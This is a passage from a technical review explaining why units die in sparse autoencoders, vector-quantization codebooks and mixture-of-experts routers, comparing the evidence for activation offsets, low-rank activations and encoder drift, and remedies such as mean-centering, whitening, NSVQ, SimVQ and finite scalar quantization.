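The squared term limits how abruptly the ideal code can change. It also favours sharing, because splitting an activation equally between two identical latents halves the squared penalty and leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. Each weight $\omega_i$ depends on how the latent's average activation compares with that of the most active 5%. In the larger experiment, a latent at that reference level had a weight of 1, and one at a hundredth of it had the maximum weight of 10. The weights are meant to spare real features from shrinkage and suppress spurious ones. They could also starve any latent that is slow to start, so Chaudhry and colleagues begin with equal weights and phase in the differences later.

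They compared the method mainly with TopK SAEs, without the revival techniques practitioners often add. In a synthetic test, they mixed a shared component into all 1,024 true directions to make them similar.

| Test, with about 32 active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar directions | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
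| Pythia 70M, 4,096 latents | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B are language models with about 70 million and 8 billion parameters. On Llama, the elastic net kept more latents alive than TopK but lost more than half of the explained variance. On Pythia, with about 16 active latents, it left more dead, 6.6% against 2.3% for TopK. More than half of the Llama latents died even with the elastic net. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this partly to limited data, since 400 million tokens may be too few to activate very specialized latents. The Llama dictionary, the larger of the two, lost a larger share of its latents under both methods. Kiselev's threshold would suggest the opposite, but the two experiments also differ in the language model and in the ratio of latents to dimensions.

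The results fit the title's claim about geometry better than the argument against L1. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, yet it had the highest death rates in the table. Chaudhry and colleagues also attribute the better use of latents to stronger penalties on very active ones, but their formula gives those latents the lowest weights. The squared term, which rewards sharing, is a more likely cause of the improvement.

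The starvation account also can't explain why the number of dead latents varied so much in the synthetic test. TopK SAEs of the same size had few dead latents when the true directions were independent, but nearly all of their latents died when the directions were similar. Unselected latents got no gradient in either case, which explains why a dead latent stays dead, but the number that died depended heavily on how the data was arranged. The shared component in that test also gave every input a large common offset, which can prevent latents from being selected even before the first training step.

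## The view that units start where the data never goes

A unit can be dead before training begins. The common offset in Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic data is one example of this problem, and the dead neurons of competitive learning are another. If modern layers lose most of their units this way, the initial positions of the data and weights determine which units die and how many. Researchers can test this by counting dead units before the first gradient step, and by moving the data or the starting weights to see whether the count falls.

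### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses on two networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, more than 80% of latents died in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. The SAE setup was the same each time, so the differences had to come from the activations.

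The layers with many dead latents had a few dimensions whose values were large and almost constant on every input. An SAE's biases are zero at the start of training, so latent $i$ has the score $w_i \cdot x$. With $\mu$ for the mean activation, the score splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of −10. Its signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so no realistic input will bring the score above zero. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the score is positive on every realistic input.

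A latent in a TopK SAE can die in two ways. Its score may be negative on every input, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. Or its score may be positive on some inputs but never among the $k$ largest, because latents with larger shifts always fill the top $k$ places.

### Predicting the death rate from γ

Outlier severity, $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, is the length of the mean $\mu$ divided by the length of $\sigma$, the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Simon and colleagues use this ratio to derive the share of latents that are dead at the start.

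Each encoder row starts as a random vector of length 1. In $d$ dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across latents. For a typical latent, the signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs. The factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel, so the standard deviation of the shift is about $\gamma$ times that of the signal.

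A latent with a negative shift survives if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one of $M$ inputs. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $a$. Out of $M$ normal draws, about one will exceed $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/M)$ standard deviations, and for 100,000 inputs $C$ is about 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero. Measured in standard deviations of the shift, this distance is $C/\gamma$, so

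$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\Big(\!-\frac{C}{\gamma}\Big)$$

To enter the top $k$, a latent has to clear a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, signals are too small to reorder the shifts, and nearly the same latents win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero:

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\Big(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\Big)$$

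For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. The formulas then give these values:

| γ | C/γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.42 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 47% | 99% |

The last column includes the latents in the column before it, since a latent that is never above zero can't enter the top 64. As $\gamma$ grows, the first rate approaches 50%, because a shift is as likely to be positive as negative. The second approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%, the rate at which the same 64 latents are active on every input. At $\gamma = 1$, only about one latent in 100,000 would stay below zero.

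On synthetic activations, the measured rates followed these curves, and the second formula became accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3. The results were the same whether Simon and colleagues changed $\gamma$ through the mean or through the spread. They then measured 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents never above zero and 0.89 for latents never in the top $k$. For AlphaFold3, with a $\gamma$ of about 15, the formula gives 98%, and about 98% of its latents were dead at the start.

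A rank correlation tests only the order of the layers, and the predicted levels were sometimes off. In some layers of ESM3 and the related ESM2, 5 to 15% fewer latents were stuck below zero than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes normally distributed signals, whose largest value in 100,000 inputs is about 4.3 standard deviations. In one ESM3 layer, the largest value was typically 8 standard deviations, enough to activate latents predicted to be dead.

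The result also depends on normalizing each token's activation before computing $\gamma$. Multiplying a token's activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents score highest on it, so differences in activation length between tokens should not affect $\gamma$. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model where those differences are large, the correlation between raw $\gamma$ and death is −0.61, so skipping normalization could make the layers with the most dead latents look the safest.

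### Why training often fails to undo the damage

Latents that are dead at the start of training can become active later. In layer 11 of GPT-2, 33% of latents are dead at the start, yet Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model in their collection.

A dead latent gets no gradient, so it revives only if other parameters change. If its score is positive on some inputs, it can enter the top $k$ when the latents already there become less active. If its score is negative on every input, it can revive only once the shared bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ learns the mean and so removes the shift. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, dead latents with positive scores on some inputs revived within about 200,000 steps. Those whose scores were always negative recovered slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. None of them recovered when Simon and colleagues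 froze the bias.

The bias took longer to approach the mean when $\gamma$ was larger. With $\gamma$ up to 5, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached only about 90% with $\gamma$ at 20, and between 50 and 70% with $\gamma$ at 30 or more. In the runs with $\gamma$ at 30 or more, between 75 and 90% of latents were still dead after those 2 million steps.

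The bias is slow because the live latents learn the mean first. An encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large, while the effect of changing the bias doesn't depend on the input's size. Once the live latents reproduce the mean, little error remains for the bias to correct. With all latents frozen, the bias learned about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had learned only 87% after a million. The delay also appeared with an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount, so Adam is not the cause.

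Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

These dynamics also explain why AuxK, a common repair, fails at high $\gamma$. AuxK is an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. It applies the ReLU first, so a latent with a negative score gets no gradient from it either. In the synthetic tests, AuxK didn't make the bias learn faster. Recovery also had a side effect. As the winning latents became less active and other latents entered the top $k$, some latents fell below zero on every input and died. At a $\gamma$ of 20, these new deaths cancelled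 about half of the gain, and AuxK prevented nearly all of them. At 30 or above, they cancelled almost the whole gain, with or without AuxK. Most of the latents stuck below zero had also been there from the start, where AuxK gives them no gradient.

### Removing the offset

If the offset causes dead latents, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues set $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to the centre of the activations before training, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every input. This *mean-centering* cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% after training with AuxK. With mean-centering, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

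The choice of centre matters because, in a few models, a small number of tokens with extreme activations pull the arithmetic mean away from the typical token. In a layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the arithmetic mean raised the initial death rate from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, which minimizes the sum of distances to the data points and is less sensitive to extremes, reduced it to zero.

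The additional live latents were useful. In the same ESM3 layer, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that could identify the concept with an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1).

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts found, ordinary start | Concepts found, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
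| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an ordinary one four times as large. But fewer dead latents did not always mean more concepts. Another way of normalizing the activations reduced the share of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than one trained on untreated activations.

A rich-get-richer process among latents doesn't easily explain these results, since centering changes only the starting value of one bias vector. But centering doesn't prevent the deaths that training causes. In a centered ReLU SAE for a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, no latents were dead from geometry at the start, but about 80% died during training with the strongest L1 penalty. Geometry and starvation therefore both cause latents to die, and $\gamma$ indicates how much geometry contributes at the start.

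### Activations that occupy too few directions

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, was the only network where centering a middle layer was not enough. Centering reduced the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. None of the remaining dead latents had scores stuck below zero. In this layer, 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance.

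When activations vary in only a few dimensions, latents can die because their scores never reach the top $k$. As an extreme illustration that is not from the paper, suppose the centered activations vary along a single direction. A latent's score is then its weight on that direction multiplied by the input's position along it. The $k$ latents with the largest weights are active when the position is positive, and the $k$ with the most negative weights are active when it is negative. At most $2k$ latents are ever active, so with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, at least 98.4% are dead. In Evo1, the median variance of live latents' scores was 2.9 times that of dead latents' scores. Some latents with moderate variance also died because their scores rose and fell with those of stronger latents and never exceeded them.

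*Whitening* rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each to the same variance. It eliminated initial death on every model in the collection. Simon and colleagues also applied it partially, changing each variance $v_j$ to $v_j^{1-\alpha}$. On Evo1, the death rate fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0, and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$. Rescaling the original coordinates without the rotation left 49% dead, since it doesn't remove the correlations between them. The drawback of whitening is that the SAE must reconstruct low-variance directions as faithfully as the important ones.

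Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, had already linked dead latents to low-dimensional activations. They measured *effective rank*, which is calculated like perplexity of use, but from each direction's share of the total spread instead of each unit's share of selections. In several families of language models, effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for the outputs of attention layers, and about 90% for the outputs of feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum to which all layers add their outputs. In a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

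Their remedy, *active subspace initialization*, changes where the latents start rather than changing the data. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most, projects the random decoder vectors onto them, and copies the result to the encoder. With 32,768 latents, this left almost no dead latents. With about a million, the method alone left more dead latents than AuxK did, although its reconstructions were better. The latents that AuxK had revived were active but contributed little. The share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1% only when Wang, Ge and colleagues also used SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only parameters with a nonzero gradient.

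They call the causal link between low rank and death unresolved, and judging by the numbers, it seems to differ from the one in Evo1. Random directions all have about the same share of their length inside a large subspace, so with an effective rank of 60% the latents should start out nearly equal. In Simon and colleagues' measurements, centering left at most 1% of latents dead at the start wherever the effective rank was above 2% of the dimensions. (They computed it from variances rather than standard deviations, which gives lower values.) The latents on attention outputs therefore probably die during training. The large contribution of SparseAdam supports this, since a change of optimizer can't affect the starting position. In the extreme cases, active subspace initialization may not help much. On Evo1 it produced low death rates only when it confined all latents to one or two directions,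 which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Codebooks that start away from the encoder's outputs

A codebook has the same weakness. For an encoder output $z$, and with $\mu$ for the mean output, the score $z \cdot e_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_j\rVert^2$ of code $j$ splits into

$$\Big(\mu \cdot e_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\Big) + (z - \mu)\cdot e_j$$

The part in brackets is the same for every input. If $\mu$ is long, the few codes that point along it have an advantage for every input. A code also has to beat all the others on at least one input to be selected at all. The split is an inference from the two layers' formulas, but experiments on codebooks also suggest it.

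Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, attribute collapse to a mismatch between the distributions of the codes and the encoder's outputs. In their simplest test, which involved no training, they drew artificial encoder outputs from one disk and codes from another, then assigned each output to its nearest code.

| Position of the codes' disk | Utilization | Perplexity of use | Mean squared error |
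|---|---|---|---|
| Centre far from the outputs' centre | 2% | 3.8 | 1.19 |
| Same centre, much smaller | 93.3% | 63.2 | 0.36 |
| Same centre, larger | 45.3% | 151.5 | 0.08 |
| Same disk | 100% | 344.9 | 0.05 |

Starting the codes in a disk centred far from the data did the most damage. When the disk was too large, many codes were too far out to be the nearest to any data point. Nearly all the codes were used when the disk was too small, but those at the edge took most of the selections, an imbalance that utilization hardly reflects.

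Fang and colleagues also prove a general condition for codes drawn at random. The distribution of codes must cover the same region as the encoder outputs, up to the boundary. This is necessary and sufficient to ensure both that every code is used once there are enough outputs and that the error vanishes once there are enough codes. The proof assumes that this region is bounded. The condition concerns only the region, so a codebook can satisfy it and still use its codes very unequally.

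Real codes move during training, so they might reach the data even if they start far from it. Fang and colleagues tested this by training codebooks on fixed artificial data. The codes started from a normal distribution around zero, and the encoder outputs came from the same distribution shifted by $m$ in every dimension, which makes $\gamma$ equal to $m$. The usual training methods, including moving averages and a method that moves unused codes toward the data, worked well with $m = 0$ and failed with $m = 5$. Competition decided which codes moved, but the starting codes were identical in both cases, so the difference came from where they started relative to the data.

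Their remedy is an additional loss that pulls the whole codebook toward the encoder's outputs. It treats both as normal distributions and measures the *Wasserstein distance* between them, which depends on the gap between the means and on the difference between the covariances. In a VQ-VAE trained on ImageNet, it produced these results:

| Codes | Utilization, standard training | Utilization, added loss |
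|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 100% |

Under standard training, each codebook used roughly 400 codes whatever its size. With 100,000 codes, the added loss also reduced the reconstruction error by about a quarter. This is good evidence that the loss helps, but weaker evidence about why codes go unused. The loss acts at every training step and gives even unselected codes a gradient, so it could work by correcting poor starting positions, by updating codes that would otherwise get no gradient, or by keeping the codes close to the encoder's outputs as they change. The artificial test is more informative about the role of the starting positions because its data is fixed.

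Starting the codes on actual encoder outputs is a natural way to avoid the mismatch. Reyhanian and Wiskott did this together with resets and smaller code vectors, and each change came with higher perplexity and lower error. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2024) found a limit to the approach in *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization*. In the abstract they attribute collapse to random initialization, but in their experiments the codes started at the cluster centres of an untrained encoder's outputs. On artificial data with ten groups, those outputs lay between about −0.1 and 0.2 and formed only five visible peaks. The codes therefore started on the data, but were crowded into a small part of the space that the trained encoder would later use.

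Zhao, Zou and colleagues instead trained the autoencoder without a codebook, placed the codes on the encoder's outputs, and then trained further with the codebook. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the ordinary model stopped improving at about 4,096 codes, while the pretrained model's perplexity kept rising and its error kept falling as they added codes. The pretrained model was slightly worse with small codebooks. A good starting position thus depends on where the encoder's outputs will be later, as well as where they are at the start.

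### Routers and the direction that all tokens share

A router's scores split the same way as an SAE's. If token vectors $x$ have mean $\mu$, expert $i$'s score is $r_i \cdot \mu + r_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, and the first term favours the same experts for every token. Kiselev's small trained router shows this in one dimension. It collapsed because a large constant bias had moved the boundary between its two experts beyond the data.

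Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, study how the geometry of the token vectors shapes routing. Their first proposition bounds the difference between two tokens' router scores. Let $R$ be the matrix of router rows and $\Pi$ the projection onto the main directions of the token vectors. Then

$$\lVert R x_a - R x_b \rVert \le \lVert R\,\Pi \rVert\, \lVert \Pi (x_a - x_b) \rVert + \lVert R (I - \Pi)(x_a - x_b) \rVert$$

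When the main directions hold nearly all the variation, the last term is small, and similar tokens must get similar scores. Similar scores don't imply similar tokens, however, since all five models examined also gave similar scores to some pairs of very different tokens. If all tokens share a strong common direction, they are all similar in this sense and tend to go to the same experts.

The second proposition shows how load balancing counteracts this. Suppose that each token vector is $\mu + \xi$, where the deviations $\xi$ average to zero, and that a loss penalizes the squared difference between each expert's average softmax weight and $1/N$. If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. The weight of expert $i$ is then about $1/N$ plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over tokens cancels the deviations and leaves

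$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( r_i \cdot \mu - \bar{r} \cdot \mu \big)^2$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average router row. The loss is near its minimum only if $r_i \cdot \mu$ is almost the same for every expert. The shared direction then adds the same constant to all scores, which changes neither the softmax nor the choice of experts. In practice a model also minimizes its prediction error, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the router only to weaken the shared direction.

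Their measurements fit this, but the models they compared differ in more than the balancing loss. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, token vectors become more alike in deeper layers, and the router responds weakly to what they share. Two models trained without a balancing loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, didn't show this weak response. But they were also trained with a different optimizer, Muon, which makes the update of each weight matrix equally strong in all directions. In Trinity Mini, the token vectors also didn't become more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress.

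Subtracting the mean from an SAE's inputs has the same effect on selection as making a router insensitive to the mean. This parallel is an inference, and the two results differ in scope. Simon and colleagues show that an offset kills latents before training, while the proposition about routers applies to one that has already adapted to balance the load. *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, does describe an early loss of experts, but attributes it to random fluctuations rather than a common offset. These fluctuations make the router settle on an arbitrary subset of experts, which depends on the starting weights and the random seed. The other experts then receive no gradient and stay unused.

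*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) tests this view more directly. The experiments used small language models, with 55 and 108 million active parameters, and balanced the load with an adjustable bias on each expert's score. With Muon on most of the network, the inputs to the first router in the smaller model had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 under the optimizer AdamW. Early in training, the busiest expert in that layer received four to seven times its fair share. Mean-centering the router's inputs, by subtracting the batch mean, removed the overload during the first 3,000 steps and changed the loss by less than 0.003. Imbalance can also have other causes, since some of Hernanz's other settings needed even larger corrective biases without a shared direction in the inputs.

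The offset in this router was much smaller than in the SAEs with mass death. If token vectors have similar lengths and independent deviations from the mean, their average cosine similarity is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, so 0.4 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.8. An SAE with that value would start with almost no dead latents. The comparison is rough because a trained router's rows can align with the mean more closely than random ones. The router's corrective bias also rises for any expert with too few tokens, even if that expert gets no gradient, and in Hernanz's models it cancelled the shared preference within hundreds of steps. A dead latent, by contrast, has no bias of its own that can still change, so it depends on the slow shared one.

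## The view that units fall behind a moving input

In a vector-quantized model, a code that starts in a good position could still fall out of use because the encoder keeps changing. Each training step shifts the encoder's output for nearly every image but moves only the codes that the current batch selects. If a code's inputs drift far enough before its next selection, other codes may end up closer to them, and the first code stops getting updates.

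A one-dimensional illustration, not taken from any of the papers, shows why the speed of the encoder's movement matters. Ten codes sit at 1, 2, …, 10, and the encoder's outputs spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5, so each code wins a tenth of them. One large update then moves every output up by 5. Codes 1 to 5 now win nothing, and code 10 wins 60%. As the codes still in use spread out over the new range, code 6 moves away from code 5, which starts winning outputs again, but codes 1 to 4 stay dead even if the encoder never moves again. If the outputs had moved up in many small steps, each code could have followed the outputs it was winning, and all ten would have stayed in use.

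### The mismatch between codes and encoder outputs

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, gave an early account of why codes fall behind the encoder's outputs. Only selected codes get a gradient, so the codebook adjusts more slowly than the encoder, and a high learning rate widens the gap.

The main demonstration used an image classifier with a codebook of 1,024 codes in the middle. K-means clustering of the network's own features set the initial codes, so all of them were in use at the start. After a single update, fewer than half were still active, and within 16 updates the share was approaching 1%. The starting method still mattered in a separate comparison, where 81.4% of codes were active with a K-means start and 6.8% with a random one. The 81.4% is hard to reconcile with the early drop, unless many codes recovered later or the second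 count used more data.

Their remedy gives all codes a shared position and scale:

$$e_i = m + s \odot c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the part specific to code $i$, $m$ and $s$ are vectors shared by the whole codebook, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The gradient from a selected code also changes $m$ and $s$, which moves every other code. In the same type of classifier, this *affine reparameterization* raised the perplexity of code use from 32 to 300 and accuracy from 64.1% to 70.4%. Both versions started from K-means, so poor initialization is unlikely to explain the difference. Huh and colleagues also found that gradually raising the learning rate from a low starting value improved code use, as expected if the codes need time to catch up.

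### How drift undoes a good start

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, call encoder drift the fundamental cause of codebook collapse. They start with codes at a K-means solution, where each code is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. If the encoder were frozen, the codes would on average stay there, because the pulls on each code from its assigned outputs cancel.

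Now let the encoder train on one image, $x_1$. Its parameters $\theta$ change by $\Delta\theta$, and the code selected for $x_1$ moves toward the output. A second image, $x_2$, belongs to a different code. Its output has changed as well, because both images pass through the same encoder:

$$z_e^{(1)}(x_2) \approx z_e^{(0)}(x_2) + J(x_2)\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $J(x_2)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The code for $x_2$ has not moved, so the new output may lie closer to another code. This explains how a code loses one input, but a code dies only when it has lost all its inputs. Lu and colleagues add simulations with 16 codes and 1,500 points in a plane, in which the whole cloud of points shifts, stretches, shrinks or splits. Codes with moving-average updates failed to keep up with these changes.

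The argument implies that larger codebooks are more vulnerable. If all $K$ codes were equally likely to be selected, a batch of $n$ encoder outputs would select any given code at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/K)^n$. In the ImageNet experiments of *NSVQ*, a batch of 128 images gives 32,768 outputs. Practically every code in a codebook of 1,024 would move at each step, but only about 39% would in a codebook of 65,536, even with equal use, while the encoder moves every time. This calculation is an inference from the published settings, but with it the drift view can explain why larger codebooks tend to lose a larger share of their codes, an explanation Kiselev's feedback model lacked.

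This view also implies that larger batches should reduce collapse. *Beyond Stationarity* reports a test of this prediction, in which reconstruction error fell steadily as batch size rose. The test is weak because it tracked only the error and used a codebook of 64 codes. Each image gave 4,096 encoder outputs, so even a batch of one image could have selected every code. The improvement may instead come from less noisy gradients.

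### A feedback loop through the encoder's gradient

In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues add a second half to the argument, in which dead codes make the drift worse. Let $\epsilon = z_q - z_e$ be the quantization error, and let $\ell(z)$ be the loss as a function of the decoder's input. The straight-through estimator gives the encoder the gradient at $z_q$, although the encoder produced $z_e$. To first order, the two gradients differ by

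$$\nabla \ell(z_q) - \nabla \ell(z_e) \approx H\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $z_e$. As codes fall behind and die, the remaining ones represent the outputs less closely, so $\epsilon$ grows and the encoder's gradient becomes less accurate. The encoder then makes worse updates, which can cause further drift and leave more codes behind.

The last link is the least certain, since a less accurate gradient is not necessarily larger. The loop can also stop. Huh and colleagues, who had already measured this gradient gap, found that it spikes during collapse but can later shrink to zero. The commitment loss trains the encoder to match its outputs to the few codes still in use, and quantization then changes those outputs very little. A collapsed codebook can therefore be stable, with accurate gradients even though most of its codes are unused.

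To test the loop, Lu and colleagues multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10 and kept the other settings fixed. They measured drift as the root-mean-square change in the encoder's outputs for a fixed set of images between checkpoints. In ordinary training, as the learning rate rose, drift increased, more positions switched to a different code, utilization collapsed and reconstructions became very poor. In a second series, they added a loss that also moves unselected codes and replaced dead codes with copies of active ones. Drift and switching still increased with the learning rate, but utilization and image quality barely changed. This is the most direct evidence for the drift view, because the experiment manipulates the supposed cause. It is weaker evidence about which protection worked and why, because replacement revives a dead code regardless of why it died.

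Another experiment, in an appendix to *NSVQ*, tests the rival explanation that codes start in the wrong place. Lu and colleagues trained an autoencoder without a codebook until it converged, placed the codes by K-means on its outputs, and then switched on quantization. Utilization gradually fell as the encoder continued to drift, a decline that bad initial placement can't explain. A parallel run with the encoder frozen would have shown whether drift was necessary, but the paper instead offers a proof that the codes settle at a K-means solution in that case. Zhao, Zou and colleagues found a benefit from a similar pretraining step, which is compatible with this result because a better start can help even if drift later undoes part of it.

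### Moving the codes that the layer did not select

If codes die because they stand still, they should survive if something moves them along with the encoder. Ideally, each unselected code would move by as much as the outputs of its own inputs had moved. Computing those shifts for every code is too expensive, so *Beyond Stationarity* assumes that nearby outputs shift together and weights each code's update by its distance from the current output $z$:

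$$\Delta e_j \propto \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert z - e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,(z - e_j)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how far the effect reaches. The original derivation would have moved the code in the direction of the drift, but Lu and colleagues replaced that direction with a pull toward $z$ because it worked better in practice. The final rule therefore moves unselected codes toward the data whether or not the encoder has drifted, and the starvation view would also predict its success.

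*NSVQ* turns the rule into a loss. For encoder output $z_i$, code $j$ gets the weight

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i - e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert z_i - e_l\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

and the loss adds up $p_{ij}\lVert z_i - e_j\rVert^2$ over all codes except the selected one, which already has the embedding loss. The weights count as constants in the backward pass. A small temperature $\tau$ limits the pull to the closest codes, while a large one spreads it widely; both extremes gave worse results than the chosen value of 0.35. The decoder still receives a single code, so the compression is unchanged.

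The second part of *NSVQ* stops the drift itself by freezing the encoder once the commitment loss has failed to improve for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The codes and the decoder continue to train. On ImageNet, the freeze came around epoch 50 of 70. For three epochs after the freeze, Lu and colleagues also switch off adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell reconstructions from real images and the autoencoder learns to fool it.

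On ImageNet, the new loss alone raised utilization from 1.4% to 99.1%. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, freezing alone left utilization at 36%, while the new loss and replacement without freezing gave 99%. Freezing came too late to save codes that had already died, and a dead code gets no gradient from a frozen encoder either. Freezing did improve image quality, as measured by *rFID*, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and original images and is lower for better reconstructions. On ImageNet, rFID fell from 2.24 without freezing to 2.10 with the full schedule, but rose to 2.59 when adversarial training continued through the freeze.

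### One map for the whole codebook

SimVQ, from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, moves every code without a distance rule. It draws a random vector $c_j$ for each code, freezes these vectors, and trains a single square matrix $W$. The codes are $e_j = c_j W$. When the layer selects code $k$ for an output $z$, a gradient step on the embedding loss with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$, and every code moves as a result:

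$$\Delta e_j = 2\eta\,(c_j \cdot c_k)\,(z - e_k)$$

This expression follows from the paper's loss, though the paper does not write it out. The selected code moves toward $z$, and every other code moves in the same or the opposite direction, depending on the sign of $c_j \cdot c_k$. With 128-dimensional normal vectors, a single input pushes about half of the other codes in the opposite direction, and a typical unselected code moves about 9% as far as the selected one. The codebook therefore comes to match the encoder's outputs only through the combined effect of many inputs. As written, the map has no offset term, so it can rotate and stretch the codebook but can't shift it as a whole, unlike the shared mean of Huh and colleagues, which can.

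Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with two target points, sampled around (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and ten codes sampled around the origin. When the codes were trained directly, only the two nearest the targets moved. When the code vectors were frozen and only the map was trained, all ten moved toward the targets. When both were trained, again only the two nearest codes moved noticeably. Those two could reach the targets by changing their own vectors, so the loss dropped to zero before the map had changed enough to move the other eight much.

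SimVQ freezes the vectors because Zhu and colleagues conclude that training both parts may bring collapse back. In their ImageNet experiment, however, utilization stayed at 100% with trainable vectors, and rFID was 2.31 instead of 2.24. A real encoder keeps moving and sends outputs to many codes, so the selected vectors can't remove the whole error in a few steps as they did in the toy problem. Zhu and colleagues also attribute collapse more to sparse updates than to drift. SimVQ gives every code a gradient and a way to follow the encoder, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

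The map does not always prevent collapse. In *VP-VAE*, Zhai, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained SimVQ on photographs and on recorded speech. With 256 codes, the perplexity of code use was about 241 on photographs but about 1 on speech. They suspect that silence and quiet passages produce very similar outputs early in training, so a few codes are used more than the rest and the imbalance then grows. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had reported full utilization of 4,096 codes on another speech collection, with a different autoencoder. The outcome evidently depends on details of the data or the model that neither paper isolates.

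### Designs with nothing to fall behind

Codes can't lag behind an encoder if they never have to move. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, replaced the learned codebook with a fixed grid. Their method, FSQ, reduces the encoder output to a few dimensions, usually fewer than ten, limits the range of each and rounds it to one of $L$ levels. For odd $L$, the rule can be

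$$\hat{z}_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh z_i\big)$$

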